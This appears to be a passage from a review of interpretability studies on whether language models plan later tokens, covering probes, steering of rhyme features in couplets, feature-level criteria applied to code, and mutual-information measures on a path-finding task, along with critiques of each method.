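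In stories too, as with several of the Sokoban probes, a probe can predict a later word from a hidden state that has little effect on that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced an animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. But replacing the hidden state there with one from another story produced the other story's animal less than 10 per cent of the time in every model tested. The model can still attend to the opening sentence, so it may not rely on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to choose the animal.

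### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning.

Their clearest positive result is lookahead in the full sense, but only one word ahead. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models they analysed in detail, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always produced "a". Switching off features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly produced "a", strengthening those features made "an" much more likely, but strengthening random features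 did not.

Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added those for a different rhyme. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, whereas they ordinarily rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, so they met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original one, and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words of the steered line did not seem to lead to the new rhyme any better than those of the original.

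Maar and colleagues tested the second condition in a way that removes the surface cue. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If the model had written the second line towards a rhyme, the rest of that line should still lead to the rhyme without the first line. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. This could partly reflect the subject of the poem, since a line about an injury may well end in "pain". But lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one, even though the first line had not changed. In one example, steering Gemma2 9B away from "sing" gave "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

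Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen keep both the first line and the steering in their test, so the model has other sources for the rhyme and may depend less on the words before it. Maar and colleagues remove those sources but delete only one word, so their result could come from a very short preparation, such as writing "sun and" before "rain".

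Both teams' findings about the models' internals also suggest that the rhyme takes effect late. In the larger Qwen3 models, features that signal the approaching end of a line make the model retrieve the rhyme from the first line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry the rhyme forward but mostly affect word choice near the end of the line. Deleting the last three or four words in the regeneration test would help show how early the rhyme starts to affect a line's wording.

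### Criteria for planning, applied to code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned these ideas into a test for individual features. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria:

- The later token is among those the feature most strongly promotes.
- Suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

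If a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears, they call the case improvisation. They make no judgment if the token was already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The model rhymed correctly, but no features met both criteria. Those promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word, so there was no sign that the model had planned the rhyme.

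They then applied the test to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list by the second value in each entry, which requires an index of 1 later in the line. Suppressing a feature that promotes "1" made the model close the bracket without writing the index.

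This example also shows a weakness of the second criterion. Each token depends on the ones before it, so changing the next token can be enough to remove the later one. Here, once the bracket has closed, there is no place left for the index. Suppressing unrelated features strongly enough to change the next token would show how often this happens without a plan.

Before instruction tuning, the base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Nainani and colleagues found that the base model also plans, though sometimes towards the wrong token, and concluded that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The planning tasks may also be harder, which would lower the base model's score whether or not it plans.

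### Measuring shared information instead of training probes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* used probes on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. The probes predicted the next token clearly better than chance, but their results at longer distances were inconclusive, with low accuracy and no clear pattern. The researchers also object that a probe's score depends on how variable its target is. If the target is always zero, a probe can predict it perfectly even though the hidden state contains no information about it.

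They used mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here A summarises all the hidden states before the first output token, and B summarises the final hidden state from which the model chooses a later token. Hidden states are too large for direct estimates, so the researchers trained separate networks to compress each A into one of 256 codes and each B into one of 64. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. The compression discards a lot of detail, so they compared values only within the same experiment.

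In the grammar task, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, the model received a shuffled list of connections and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the route had two intermediate points, the early hidden states shared more information with the second than with the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal.

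The prompt allows a simpler explanation. Only two points connect directly to the goal, so the model can narrow down the second intermediate point just by finding the goal in the list. Mutual information can't distinguish this cue from a plan, and the study includes no interventions to test whether the model uses the information. The measure also doesn't separate preparation for later tokens from information that already helps with the next one, which myopic training is meant to do.

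The researchers also looked for signs that the model considers more than one route. Each map had two correct routes and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. When the model wrote one correct route, its early hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with a decoy. The ratio was 1.45 on longer routes. All the routes are in the prompt, so hidden states that just copied the prompt should not match the other correct route better than a decoy. But only the correct routes include a point next to the goal, and that point makes up a smaller part of a longer route, so the same cue could explain some of the difference.
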